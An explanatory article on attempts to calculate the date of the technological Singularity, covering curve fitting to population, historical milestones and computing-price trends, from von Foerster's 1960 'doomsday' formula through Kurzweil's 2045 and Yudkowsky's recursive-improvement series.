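# Can the date of the technological Singularity be calculated?

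## What the Singularity is, and how a curve can yield a date

University of Illinois researchers Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ and calculated that it went to infinity at about Friday 13 November 2026. A little over 8 billion people were alive that day, and Gibbs (2026) reported that morning in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that many countries were more concerned about low birth rates than about crowding.

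The 1960 calculation was about population. People have since used similar calculations to date the technological Singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence or runaway growth transforms human affairs. Their answers include 2004, 2045 and a Tuesday in July 2034. Whether anyone can calculate such a date, and how closely, is a separate question from whether the event will happen, or happen soon. A person could reject every curve in the literature and still expect smarter-than-human machines next year, since an engineering breakthrough does not have to follow a smooth trend.

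### Senses of the word

The word "singularity" entered this subject through a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers used the word to mean different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counted nine meanings in use and complained that authors conflate them. A date for the Singularity marks a different thing under each meaning.

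The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The date in this case is the day the first such machine starts work, which Good thought would more likely than not fall within the twentieth century. More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. The date therefore depends on whether software feedback is enough to set off an explosion or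 one or both of the slower loops are also needed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) kept superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity but stressed its effect on forecasting, calling the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030 and allowed for several routes: computers, large networks, links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. The date therefore marks the end of the period about which people can still make sensible predictions, rather than the arrival of any one invention.

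The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the Singularity as a merger of human thinking with technology. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described it as a future period in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) still put it at around 2045, by which time people are supposed to have extended their brains with millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. Such a period has no obvious first day, so its date depends on how much merging one decides to count as the Singularity.

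In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero and is undefined at zero. Kurzweil explains this example but says growth rates will stay finite, and his 2024 book treats the word as a metaphor. Sandberg found few people, if any, who consider infinite progress plausible. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) nevertheless recommends the mathematical sense as a definition, because people disagree about what level of machine intelligence exceeds the human level, and a function that goes to infinity passes every level anyone could propose. Kendiukhov calls this case a "strong singularity" and calls it a "weak singularity" when machines merely overtake humans.

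A curve can help date the Singularity in only some of these senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into three schools and attributed the claim that dates are predictable to only one, the school of accelerating change, whose advocates include Kurzweil. The schools' strongest claims also conflict. Extending the present trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 contradicts Vinge's school, which holds that nobody can foresee anything after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's school, which holds that progress would by then run at the speed of machines and outpace the old trend. A curve fitted to human history could at best date the arrival. Sandberg is more doubtful, and thinks historical data can probably neither support nor undermine the idea of an intelligence explosion, because the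 idea does not depend on a long acceleration beforehand.

### Growth curves

The calculations use three curves, and Von Foerster and colleagues explain how a population could follow each one. If every member adds new members at a constant rate, growth is exponential. If crowding lowers that rate, growth is logistic. If a larger population cooperates better and so raises the rate, growth can be hyperbolic.

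The formula for exponential growth is

x = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

where x₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. T never changes. However large x has become, the next doubling takes as long as the last, so x is finite on every date in the calendar. No date stands out, either. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but the knee is a product of the graph paper: stretch the vertical axis to take in larger values and it moves to the right.

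Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve,

x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

in which K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the midpoint. While x is far below K the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At m it has reached half of K and is rising at its fastest, and from there it slows and levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes grow roughly like this. The logistic curve does have a date of its own, m, and a few of the authors in Sandberg's survey mean exactly that by the Singularity: the moment of fastest change, after which things calm down.

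Hyperbolic growth has the simplest formula of the three:

x = C/(t* − t)

Here t is the calendar date, t* is a fixed future date and C is a constant that sets the scale. The divisor is the time left until t*. Whenever the time left halves, x doubles, so each doubling takes half the time left and ends before t*. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times for the 1960 population curve of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

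Take C = 200 and t* = 2030, so that x = 200/(2030 − t).

| Year | Years left | x | 1/x | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1930 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 50 years |
| 1980 | 50 | 4 | 0.25 | 25 years |
| 2005 | 25 | 8 | 0.125 | 12.5 years |
| mid-2017 | 12.5 | 16 | 0.0625 | 6.25 years |

The doubling times 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings fit between 1830 and 2030. By this formula, x passes 1,000 in October 2029 and a million less than two hours before 2030 begins. For 2030 the formula divides by zero, and for 2031 it gives minus 200, which is meaningless.

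The column for 1/x shows how to find t* when it is unknown. Inverting the formula gives 1/x = (2030 − t)/200, a straight line that drops by 0.005 a year and reaches zero in 2030. An analyst can therefore plot 1/x against the year for each observation, fit a straight line through the points and read off the year in which it reaches zero. With perfect data, two points would be enough. Someone in 1930 who knew that 1/x had fallen from 1 to 0.5 in a century would have expected it to reach zero in 2030. For an exponential, 1/x halves at equal intervals and never reaches zero, and for a logistic curve it falls towards 1/K but stays above it.

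Real data are rough, which can make it hard to tell a hyperbola from other curves. An exponential that also equals 1 in 1830 and 2 in 1930 stays within about 6 percent of the hyperbola throughout that century. A logistic curve through the same two points, with a ceiling at 1,000, would differ from that exponential by a fraction of a percent. Historical estimates often have errors much larger than these differences, so an observer in 1930 might have had no way to choose among the three curves. Yet the exponential only reaches 4 in 2030, when the hyperbola goes to infinity.

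The same choice comes up with current measurements of AI. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on an internet forum, fitted a hyperbola to those estimates, reported that it fit better than an exponential, and obtained a date in the near future. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, found a serious error in the post and concluded that the exponential fits better. If the reply is right, those data don't yield a date.

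Shrinking doubling times also have to shrink quickly enough to produce a finite date. Sandberg's survey gives the general rule for growth of the form dx/dt = g·x^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when φ is greater than 1. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the 1960 population law in this form with an exponent close to 2, which gives the hyperbola above. Some growth laws fall between these two cases. In one that the roboticist Hans Moravec examined, successive doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential but has no final date. The same is true of Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. When Moravec made the feedback slightly stronger by squaring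 a logarithm in the equation, growth again reached infinity at a finite date. A century or two of rough data probably couldn't distinguish between laws that differ so little.

### Blow-up, threshold and target dates

A blow-up date is the time t* at which a fitted hyperbola goes to infinity. The analyst chooses the data and the formula, and the fit gives a date without anyone having to define how much intelligence or growth would count as a Singularity. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* gets the July 2034 date this way. It fits a hyperbola separately to five measures of AI progress and takes the date from the only one that curved towards infinity.

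Strictly, a blow-up date is the latest date by which a trend must stop following its growth law, because nothing in the world becomes infinite. Sandberg compares it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of those theories. He also quotes the researchers Johansen and Sornette, for whom such a singularity foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime". The formula does not determine whether the trend ends in superintelligence, a slowdown or a collapse.

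A threshold date is the date at which a fitted curve, extended beyond its data, crosses a level that the analyst chose beforehand. Any rising curve that reaches the level can give such a date. For an exponential, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Kurzweil's 2045 is a threshold date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as a trend in computer hardware combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. The date depends on the guess as much as on the trend. Kendiukhov remarks that even if we know machine intelligence grows exponentially, we know almost nothing about when it will overtake people unless we also know how far it has to go.

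Exponential growth makes the date less sensitive to that distance, however. In Kendiukhov's illustration, machine performance doubles every 18 months and human intelligence starts 100 times higher, so the machines catch up in about ten years. A tenfold error in the gap would move that date by less than five years. Kendiukhov then assumes that once machines take over designing machines, their rate of improvement becomes proportional to the square of their ability. This is the hyperbolic law, and under it their ability becomes infinite a little over two years later. Unlike the ten years, which depend on a measurement of the gap, these two years depend wholly on an assumption about what machines will do after they close it, and past performance cannot test that assumption.

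A target date is a date by which someone hopes to bring the Singularity about. President Kennedy's 1961 goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade was a target of this kind; it expressed an intention and came with money and engineers. Setting a target can be sensible, but missing it reflects on the plan and doesn't show that the curves were wrong. It is easy to mistake a target for a calculated date when people keep repeating the year without saying where it came from.

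Kurzweil and others who fit such curves hold that the acceleration is regular enough to calculate at least a rough date. Critics such as the physicist Theodore Modis, who fitted a logistic curve to the history of complexity, expect the curves to level off before that date. Others hold that no one can calculate a society's future, however well a formula fits its past.

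## Dates calculated from population and the record of history

People have calculated blow-up dates from estimates of population and economic output, and from lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. They argue that growth has followed one simple law for thousands or billions of years.

### The population curve of 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues began with what they called productivity, the yearly birth rate per person minus the yearly death rate. A population of *N* people with productivity *a* grows by *aN* people per year. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers productivity, as in logistic growth.

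The three authors thought human beings might be different because they communicate. Their argument came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Animals that cannot communicate compete in a game where one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and once the coalitions link everybody, the whole population is in effect a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition may be better at removing dangers and raising living standards, so productivity could rise with numbers. The authors wrote this as

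a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Putting this into the growth law and solving it gives

N = K/(t* − t)^k

in which K sets the scale and t* is the blow-up date, which they named "doomsday". When k equals 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola, and productivity is proportional to population: if the number of people doubles, so does the growth rate per head.

The authors searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, covering about 100 generations from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any they suspected of merely repeating another. They then fitted the curve by least squares, which picks the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The best value of t* was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. K came to 179 billion and k to 0.990, plus or minus 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve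 by about 7 percent.

The value of k is perhaps the most striking of these results. The method allowed for any strength of cooperation, but fitting it to the data gave a value of almost exactly 1, the simplest case.

They also wrote that, with the formula and the population evidence of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The first two errors are about a quarter of the time then remaining until the date, and Napoleon's is about a seventh. If a law is real, its predictions should converge on the same date as data accumulate. But they did not publish the calculations, and they chose the formula after seeing the whole record, when nobody at Charlemagne's court would have had a reason to prefer it to an exponential.

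They put the error at about ten years for a calculation made in their own time, because they had to extend the curve only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That percentage is measured in calendar years, and over those years the curve rises from just under 3 billion people to infinity.

Extended backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person 200 billion years ago, which is many times the age of the universe. The authors reported this and accepted that the law held only over a limited range, because their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

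They did not think that hunger would end the growth. Several technological revolutions had kept people fed while population stayed close to the curve, and they expected this to continue for at least three more generations. Instead of starving, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". To avoid this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep births equal to deaths. At the time, this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The date therefore depended on people continuing as before, which they hoped would not happen.

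The choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, and according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, he supposedly picked his birthday for its humour. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The birthday was consistent with the fitted date of 2026.87, since any day from 12 to 16 November rounds to that value. But the calculation had an error of five and a half years either way, so it could not identify even the month.

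### Letters, projections and forecasts

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* said in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. The physicist Keay, writing in New Zealand the following year, said in *Future Of The Human Race* that few population studies had had such a "startling impact". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists three Walt Kelly cartoons that refer to the paper, along with the scientific replies.

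The journal Science, which had published the paper, printed two batches of letters about it, in a debate that Sciencing describes as rich and at times petty. Robertson, Bond, Cronkite, Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot wrote in March 1961, and Von Foerster and colleagues replied in the same issue. The demographer Ansley Coale also wrote that year. Von Foerster and colleagues published a further reply in June and another, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", in April 1962.

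Demographers distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection is a calculation of what will follow if birth and death rates take certain values, and it can be correct even if those values never occur. A forecast states what will happen. Official demographers generally publish projections and let readers decide whether to treat them as forecasts. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, because it gives the date on the condition that population grows as it had for two thousand years. The paper's sentence about predicting doomsday to within ten years reads like a forecast. Slower growth after 1960 would refute that forecast but not the projection. However, such a projection is informative about the future only if there is some reason to expect its condition to hold.

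Demographers had older reasons to distrust a curve fitted to a whole population. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, traces the dispute to the 1920s, when the biologist Raymond Pearl treated a nation's population as a single organism growing towards a limit set by its food supply. Alfred Lotka and Louis Dublin, statisticians at an insurance company, worked instead from birth and death rates at each age. Age matters because two countries with equal populations can have very different numbers of births if one has many more young adults. In the 1930s the population of the United States grew more slowly than the biologists had predicted, although food was abundant, and by the Second World War the statisticians' approach had won. The 1960 formula, like Pearl's, uses only the total population and ignores age.

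Curves with a ceiling had also done badly. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021) recounts that Pearl and others predicted a series of maximum world populations, and that the actual population passed each one. The hyperbola had no maximum, so it could not fail in this way. In 1987 Umpleby, a former student of von Foerster, could still publish a piece in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although the growth rate had already begun to fall.

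### A later date from population and the economy

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for the same kind of growth in a wider set of data. They used world population and world economic output from the year 0 to 1998, and six share indices, the longest of which, the Dow Jones, went back to 1790. They also defended the use of totals. Engineers can better predict when a material under stress will break by adding together the sounds of all its tiny cracks than by studying each sound in detail. Johansen and Sornette thought that a society might be similar, with its overall course clearer than its parts.

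Their explanation for the acceleration begins with the logistic curve, in which a population levels off at a fixed ceiling. But people raise their ceiling by inventing farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

Johansen and Sornette showed that several factors together can make growth reach infinity at a finite date, even when none would do so alone. In one version of their model, the population is constant and new knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to the power θ and on capital raised to the power β. If capital stays fixed, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date only when θ is greater than 1. If capital grows along with output, θ and β need only add up to more than 1, as they do when each is 0.6. Johansen and Sornette used this interaction to explain why population and share prices might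 both reach infinity on the same date.

The population estimates they quote are higher than the values from the 1960 formula, especially for early dates.

| Year | 1960 formula | Estimate quoted in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 million | 300 million |
| 1600 | 445 million | 600 million |
| 1804 | 850 million | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |

The formula implies that population grew almost thirtyfold between the time of Christ and 1960, whereas it grew tenfold according to later estimates. The 1960 paper's typical deviation of 7 percent therefore measures how well the curve matched the figures the paper used, some of which were probably very inaccurate.

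Johansen and Sornette found it hard to extract a date by fitting a hyperbolic curve directly, because many different dates gave almost equally small errors. When they set the date in advance, at 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, the later dates matched recent data better and early data worse. When they let the date vary in a slightly more general formula, they obtained 2078 from population, 2068 from the Dow Jones and 2067 from the S&P, another American share index, but they considered these dates unreliable.

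They then proposed that the ups and downs around the curve were waves that become shorter as the blow-up date approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Adding these waves to the population formula cut the typical error to about a quarter of its earlier size and gave 2056 as the best date, with a second solution at 2079. To check the result, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of which left out up to three points at the beginning or the end. Seven versions gave similar results, from which they estimated 2052 plus or minus 10, but the version that stopped in 1970 did not agree. A more elaborate formula gave 2053 for the Dow Jones, but they had thrown out most of the fits to that index because the constants looked implausible.

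The margin of plus or minus 10 years mostly reflects how much adding or removing a few data points moved the date. It does not account for the possibility that the waves don't exist, in which case the same population record gave a date of 2078.

Johansen and Sornette took the date as a sign of an "abrupt change of regime". They compared the change to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster as it settles. In an idealised calculation the coin completes an infinite number of turns in a finite time, but in reality friction stops it just before then. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, about 80 years before their date, and they interpreted the peak as the effect of similar friction and as evidence that the transition had already begun. Eighty years is only 4 percent of the period they studied, but it is as long as a human life. Interpreting the slowdown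 this way makes the theory difficult to test, because both faster and slower growth can be taken as support for it.

They acknowledged that they did not know what would follow the transition. Their scenarios include a severe recession on a damaged planet and a society that values knowledge above material wealth, but not superintelligent machines. They also considered the settlement of other planets, which could start a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later.

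In a note added just before publication, they reported a calculation by Nottale, Chaline and Grou, who used no population figures. Their calculation was based on 14 dates of economic crisis in Western history, from the Neolithic in 6500 BC to the United States in 1975. They found that the intervals between these dates shrank by a factor of about 1.3 each time, which gave a date of 2080, plus or minus 30 years.

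### Milestone lists

Others have applied the same idea to the whole history of life. They list milestones, measure the time from each to the next, and look at how quickly the intervals shrink.

Later authors have most often used the list by the critic Theodore Modis, who named 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Others include the first flowering plants, the divergence of chimpanzees and humans, the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. The dates came from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a museum timeline and private communication with a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist.

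Kurzweil used lists of this kind for his "Countdown to Singularity" charts, which show how long ago each milestone happened and how long it was until the next one. The scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by the same amount. On these scales, the points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology form one continuous process of exponential acceleration.

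Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, pointed out that the line is not exponential. On a chart with two logarithmic scales a straight line with this slope is a hyperbola, and a hyperbola has a blow-up date, which Kurzweil never calculated. Korotayev did so for the version of the chart that uses Modis's list. He divided one by each interval to get a rate in milestones per year, so that an interval of 100 years became a rate of 0.01. He then looked for the blow-up date that gave the closest fit and arrived at

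rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The fit has an R-squared of 0.999, meaning that the formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev gives an R-squared of 0.28 for the best exponential. A high R-squared does not show that the date is right, but the comparison is strong evidence against an exponential description of this list.

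By the formula, the time from each of Modis's milestones to the next should be the number of years from that milestone to 2029, divided by 2.054.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone, Modis | Years to next milestone, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 2.5 million |
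| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The intervals between milestones range from 45 years to 6 billion years, yet none is more than about 55 percent longer or about 30 percent shorter than the formula predicts. This is a remarkable fit for a formula with two constants. If the formula had continued to hold, five or six more milestones comparable to the Industrial Revolution would have occurred between 2000 and the end of 2026, and by now there would be about one a year.

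Alexander Panov, working in Moscow, compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time. It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Panov supposed that each phase of history is shorter than the last by a constant factor α, which puts the nth revolution at

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where T is the length of the whole period. The time left until t* shrinks by the factor α at every step. Panov found α to be 2.67. When Korotayev applied his own method to the list, he obtained a rate of 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R-squared of 0.999, though Panov's method had put the blow-up date for the same list in 2004.

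### The argument from agreement

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first saw these lists. He disagreed with many of the descriptions and dates, and with the choice of milestones. He changed his mind when he compared the fitted formulas with each other and with the population curve of 1960.

| Record | Exponent | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| World population, Von Foerster and colleagues | 0.990 | 2026.87 |
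| Modis's milestones | 1.003 | 2029 |
| Panov's milestones | 1.01 | 2027 |

Korotayev argues that the close match between Modis's and Panov's results is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Their lists of milestones gave almost the same exponent, and dates two years apart at the end of a record that covers billions of years. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no source in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and nine were Russian translations. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both lists, and they have little in common between the Cambrian explosion, about 500 million years ago, and the appearance of modern humans. Neither author had tried to fit the formula that Korotayev used. If the milestones were arbitrary, one would expect two such different lists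 to give different laws.

One possible reason population and milestones follow the same law is that more people means more inventors, whose inventions allow the population to grow further. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that during human history, world population has multiplied by about 2.8 from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the intervals between revolutions have shrunk by a similar factor. If so, the rate of milestones is proportional to the number of people, and when population follows a hyperbola, the rate must follow a hyperbola with the same blow-up date. This would explain the agreement for the human part of the record, but not why the same curve fits the billions of years before people existed.

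The explanation also weakens the argument a little, because if population growth drives the human milestones, the population curve and the milestone lists partly measure the same process and count as fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. Modis and Panov also both looked back from about 2000 on a history whose broad outline scientists in Geneva and Moscow share, whichever books they take it from. The table leaves out the dates that Johansen and Sornette obtained from population, which are 25 to 50 years later. The agreement is better evidence that the record of past change looks hyperbolic than that the blow-up date lies within a few years of 2027.

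Korotayev himself does not expect an explosion at that date. In 2018 he wrote that there were no grounds to think population growth would speed up enormously by 13 November 2026. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2023) repeats the fits and reaches the same conclusion about technology. Korotayev regards the blow-up date as a sign that the long acceleration is ending, and thinks the slowdown began some decades before that date.

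## Dates calculated from computing power

The population and milestone formulas contain no term for machines. The best-known dates for the Singularity are threshold dates based on the price of computation. An analyst measures how fast computing has been getting cheaper, estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, and extends the price trend to the date when a computer of some chosen price can match that number.

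If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, even a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only 15 years. People who use the method value this tolerance because estimates for the brain differ enormously. But the method only predicts when the hardware will be affordable. Using it to date AI means assuming that somebody will know how to program the hardware by then.

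### Moravec and the retina

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced his estimates to the early 1970s, when he was working on computer vision and found the available mainframe far too slow for it. This conclusion was unpopular, and his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated about 10¹² per second for the brain, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do.

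For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started again from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system. Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, put the retina at a billion calculations per second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the time, and the whole brain at ten trillion, or 10¹³. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, shows how a later version of the estimate works. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

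1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. The 1988 figure was ten times lower because Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. Either way, he assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec extended the price trend and expected $10 million supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, in an invented dialogue with him. Moravec himself remembered forecasting that much computing power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, so 2010 is better read as his date for the most expensive machines.

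The hardware arrived earlier than the calculation predicted. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. But human-level AI did not follow by 2010 or for years afterwards, so the calculation succeeded only as a forecast about supercomputers.

A falling price does not guarantee that researchers get more computing power. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and according to Moravec both ran at about a million instructions per second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. Computing had become a thousand times cheaper, but budgets had shrunk just as fast. Moravec's own early dates also depended on funding, which nobody provided. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a brain's worth of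 computing in about ten years. By the end of the decade he was allowing 20 years, given an effort equal to that of the weapons laboratories.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips had about a thirtieth of the computing power in his estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he took the match as support. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

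By 2009, Moravec had pushed back his forecast again. Grace (2015) quotes him as expecting to need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, because cost reductions had slowed.

### Kurzweil's route to 2029 and 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He accepted that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and that flat silicon chips would stop shrinking by 2019. But vacuum tubes had replaced relays, and transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, so he expected a new technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend.

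His explanation has two parts. Better computers help people design the next ones, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, and this makes the growth rate itself rise. The curve he fitted was

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000, and its doubling time falls from about 14 months in that year to eight months in the late 2040s. Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. The formula reaches this level in late 2023 and the level of ten billion brains in 2049.

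In *A singularity q + a*, published when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Kurzweil (2005) put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, half his earlier estimate, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. He expected the software to come from neuroscience. He wrote that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year, so researchers would have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could build human-level AI by 2029, a date he had already published in 1999.

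The 2045 date comes from a second, much higher threshold. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of all living people at 10²⁶ calculations per second and compared it with the capacity of the machines built in one year, assuming annual spending of a trillion dollars.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Capacity of a year's new machines | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
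| Compared with all human brains | at least equal | a billion times greater |

To get from the first column to the second, yearly capacity has to double 20 to 30 times in about 14 years, or once every six to eight months. By Kurzweil's count, computing in 2005 doubled about once a year, so the date requires growth to keep speeding up for decades. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds some independent support for this acceleration in measurements of the world's computing capacity by the researchers Hilbert and López. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. Extending that acceleration also gives about 10³⁵ in the mid-2040s, but this projects almost 40 years ahead from only 21 years of data.

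AI Impacts grants that a billionfold excess might make sense as an upper bound for the Singularity, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But if machines match all of humanity's computing power in the early 2030s, it is unclear why that would not be disruptive enough. Kurzweil wrote in the book that the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough, which repeats the claim without justifying the number.

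In talks from 2024 and 2025, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he instead defined the Singularity as people expanding their own intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI, but still dated it to 2045. His earlier threshold was a billion times all human brains. Such a change should move a calculated date unless another change in the calculation cancels it, so the unchanged year suggests that he no longer derives it from the hardware curve.

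### Machines that do the research

Kurzweil's curve continues smoothly past 2029, as if it made no difference whether people or machines designed the computers. Yudkowsky recalls objecting to this at a talk in about 2004. He asked why computing would stay on the same trend once machines could think thousands of times faster than people and spend thousands of subjective years on research. By his account, Kurzweil replied that the machines' faster research was what would keep it on that trend.

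In an essay he was revising in 2001, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, had worked out the alternative. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the calculation. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers put in two years of work. Once machines as capable as people do that work, two years pass and their speed doubles. They now get through two years of work in one calendar year, after which their speed doubles again, and the next doubling takes six months. The total is

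2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This is hyperbolic growth, with a blow-up date four years after machines reach the human level. Using the hardware figures of the time and an estimate for the brain, Yudkowsky wrote, "the numbers match in: 2021". The phrase seems to refer to machines matching the brain, in which case the series would end in 2025. He added that he would like to do it sooner, and for a while his target date was 2005.

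The calculation combines a threshold date with a blow-up date, and the blow-up date depends on several assumptions. One is that a machine as fast as a brain is as good a researcher as a person, so developing the software takes no extra time. Another is that chip research consists entirely of thinking. If each new generation of chips also took three months to manufacture, no doubling could take less than three months, however fast the designers thought. The doubling times would then not add up to a finite total, and growth would be exponential, though still extremely fast.

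The third assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one instead takes r times as much work as the last, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years, which is four years when r is 1, eight years when r is 1.5, and infinite when r is 2. No machine researchers existed in 2001, so nobody could have measured r for them.

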